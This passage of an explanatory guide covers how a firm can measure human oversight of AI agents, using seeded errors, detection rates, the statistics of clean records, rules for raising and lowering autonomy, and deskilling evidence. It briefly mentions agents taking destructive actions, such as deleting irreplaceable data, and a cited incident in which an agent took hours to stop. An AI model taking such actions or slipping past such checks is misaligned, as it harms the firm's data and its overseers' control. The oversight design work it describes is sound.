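Planning speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't account for the time lost later to a bad plan. In the sprint-planning experiment, the AI-only team planned fastest and then lost 7.2 hours to one incompatible framework. Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned screen and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

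The acceptance rate, like the override rate, doesn't show whether a manager accepts the right proposals. If 80 of 100 proposals are right, a manager who accepts 80 at random will, on average, accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones.

Asking reviewers how sure they are is a weak test of whether they catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden mistake despite passing the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

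### Four measures of oversight

Four figures tell the firm more:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of proposals | Wrong proposals ÷ proposals audited | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Detection rate | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors placed | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Value of overrides | Gains from better choices − losses from worse ones − time spent | 104 − 70 − 5 = 29 hours |
| Time to undo a bad change | Time to notice + time to decide + time to repair | 40 min + 20 min + 3 hours = 4 hours |

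To measure the tool's error rate, someone who didn't review its proposals has to audit a random sample of them, including rejected ones. Auditing only accepted proposals would make the tool look better than it is, because good managers will have rejected some of the bad ones.

The detection rate needs a margin of error. With 14 of 20 seeded errors caught, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples), so the true rate could be well above or below the 70 per cent the firm assumes. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to 60 to 78 per cent. Because a reviewer who rejects every proposal would also catch every error, the firm should count the good proposals that reviewers reject.

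Suppose managers overrode 25 assignments in a month, and the two colleagues judge that 13 of the overrides saved eight hours each, seven added ten hours of work each and five made no difference. The managers spent five hours on the overrides, so the net saving was 29 hours. For small jobs, the firm could check this estimate by following the tool's proposal in a random fifth of the cases where a manager wants to override it, as the car-parts retailer did in some of its stores. It should exempt any override that rests on a recorded fact, such as Ben being away for his operation during a migration.

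Splitting the time to undo into steps shows where the delay is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that develop AI, and cites an incident at OpenAI. Software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another 2.5 hours, so faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. The invented firm can time its own steps in a drill by damaging a copy of a database and recovering it.

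For staffing, the same measure is the number of days from the start of a bad assignment until somebody else takes over. The firm can't rehearse this replacement, but it can take the dates from its decision records.

### Seeded errors in practice

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray systems insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Real weapons are very rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems.

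Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport added a fake threat to the images of 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Officers who did better on the projected images were also more likely to catch the real items, so the scores do reflect some real ability to detect threats.

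But the scores overstated the officers' performance. Officers caught 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected images, some of which look artificial. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had improved or had just learned to recognise the images.

Comparing individuals takes many tests. On average, Buser and colleagues needed 125 tests per officer in half a year before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If a score has consequences for someone, they recommend at least 80 per cent, which took 214 tests. At the invented firm, two seeded errors a month among the 30 reviewed changes would give 20 results in ten months. That is enough for a rough figure for the whole review process, but collecting 214 results for even one engineer would take almost nine years, so the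 firm shouldn't use the results to rank or discipline anyone.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the hidden mistake ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. One mistake made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example provided wouldn't expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A firm could get almost any detection rate by choosing easy or hard errors, so it should base them on real incidents and near misses.

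Some of the errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were information Litvak had deleted. People may miss different things than AI reviewers do, but a missing backup or an unmentioned customer is also easy to overlook in a change request.

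The firm can also use seeded errors to find out how long a review should take. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure caught 32 per cent of seeded errors. It caught 48 per cent with three lookups and 100 per cent with nine. The firm could compare the share of seeded errors its engineers catch after 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

Published evidence on reviewers of real AI work is scarce. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no developer of leading AI models has published such a test of the staff who review what its monitoring software flags. They also warn that people who suspect a test behave differently, so the measured rate is probably too high. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this. People fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, a figure based on six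 people.

Planting errors in colleagues' work also requires some care:

- Tell reviewers that the firm uses seeded errors, and why, but not when.
- Make sure an approved error can't take effect. The gateway that holds the cloud credentials should refuse it.
- Reveal each error as soon as the reviewer has decided, and have the reviewer check the genuine request again. Airports do this because a bag with a fake gun may also contain a real one.
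- Never plant errors during an outage, when a reviewer may mistake a real danger for a test.
- In staffing, use old cases or invented people, so that no developer hears about a placement that was never real.

Whoever writes the test errors shouldn't be responsible for the review results. In Britain, the defence technology company QinetiQ manages the test items and checks the quality of the resulting images for the regulator, according to its paper *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. At the invented firm, an engineer from another team could write the errors in an hour or two a month.

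### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the firm audits 300 changes and finds no harmful ones. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of n harmless changes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n changes in a row are harmless, the highest plausible rate of harmful changes is roughly 3 ÷ n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in n changes is about 5 per cent. After 300 harmless changes, the rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.2 per cent, the firm needs about 1,500 harmless changes in a row.

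| Harm rate to rule out | Harmless changes needed | At 900 server resizes a month | At 5 live deletions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 days | 5 years |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 7 weeks | 25 years |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 28 years | 5,000 years |

These figures assume that someone audits every change. At five minutes each, 1,500 audits take 125 hours. The figures also assume that the tool and its work stay the same throughout, but no AI product will stay the same for 25 years.

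Therefore, neither a long, good record nor advance testing can justify letting an agent delete irreplaceable data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to handle situations nobody has listed, so nobody can list all the ways the agents might fail. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. But a supervisor may miss a rare, disastrous action, so agents also need limits set in advance, such as a deletion lock they can't remove.

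### Raising and lowering autonomy

A firm shouldn't give a tool more autonomy on the strength of good results alone. It first has to change whatever made the decision risky. Enlarging a live database, for example, needs approval because a mistake can do harm within minutes. Suppose the firm adds a standby copy that takes over automatically if an enlargement fails, which cuts the typical loss to $500. By the break-even rule, with a $10 review and a detection rate of 70 per cent, approval then costs more than it saves if fewer than 2.9 per cent of the agent's proposals are harmful.

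To show that the rate is that low, the firm needs about 105 audited proposals, none of them harmful. At 15 a month, this takes seven months. The two to four weeks of supervised use that Microsoft suggests for its Azure agent would produce at most 15 audited proposals. Even if all 15 were harmless, the true harm rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

The firm could then raise the autonomy by one degree, for this kind of change only, if

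- the audits meet a target that it set beforehand,
- a drill shows that the standby copy really does take over,
- limits on the number and timing of changes are in place, and
- the tool's owner agrees in writing.

Staffing proposals stay at advice or approval whatever the results, but good results could justify shorter reviews of small jobs.

Lowering autonomy should be much easier than raising it. Any engineer on duty should be able to do it immediately, and the owner can investigate afterwards. The firm should lower it automatically after a serious incident, if logs go missing, or if reviewers fall so far behind that they start skimming. It should also do so if the error rate rises by more than chance is likely to explain. If 1 per cent of changes are normally harmful and the firm audits 100 a month, it will find four or more harmful changes in only about one month in 50, so four is a reasonable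 threshold. Some alarms will be false, and each of those will lead to a few days of extra approvals.

Some changes make the old results unreliable, so the firm has to repeat part of the testing:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new weights | The tool makes different mistakes | Old cases, two weeks of silent running, and the count of harmless changes from zero |
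| New data source | The tool treats missing or outdated facts as true | An audit of the facts behind 50 proposals |
| Reorganisation | The tool relies on old teams and roles | The error rate and the spread of good jobs, for the teams affected |

Until the results are in, the tool should have one degree less autonomy over anything that affects customers or staff. Each update therefore adds review work, which is a good reason to ask suppliers to let the firm stay on one version for several months. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the firm has to treat any unexplained shift in the tool's proposals as it would a new version.

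There is little evidence on how well rules like these work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their tools. The numbers above are a starting point, and the firm should adjust them after the first year.

### Keeping the ability to work without the tool

Lowering the tool's autonomy only helps if somebody can still do the work. The evidence on whether AI erodes skills is mixed, and it comes from medicine, programming and puzzles rather than project planning.

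The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

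*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After allowing for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding one were almost the same before and after. However, the result is also consistent with a fall to about 27 per cent or a rise to about 39, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also finds the results reassuring.

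There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. That group didn't finish significantly faster, and it averaged 50 per cent in a later quiz without AI, compared with 67 per cent for the others. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI changes needs most.

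Scores seemed to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Those who left most of the writing or fault-finding to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 per cent, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. The programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have learned more because they were more curious.

Managers can't judge these skills from work done with the tool. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), companies' usage data mostly show people using skills they already have, not whether newcomers are acquiring any.

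The invented firm should therefore test people without the tool. Each team could plan one sprint in six without it. At the pace of the teams in the sprint-planning experiment, this would take about four extra hours per person a year. New project managers should do this more often, since they have the most to learn.

Engineers need practice at recovery too. Every three months, a different engineer could restore a copy of the orders database from its backup without the agent's help, while a colleague times it. If this normally takes three hours and the engineer needs nine, the firm has found a risk that would not show up in its error rates. It should reduce the agent's autonomy over live databases until more of its engineers can restore one themselves.
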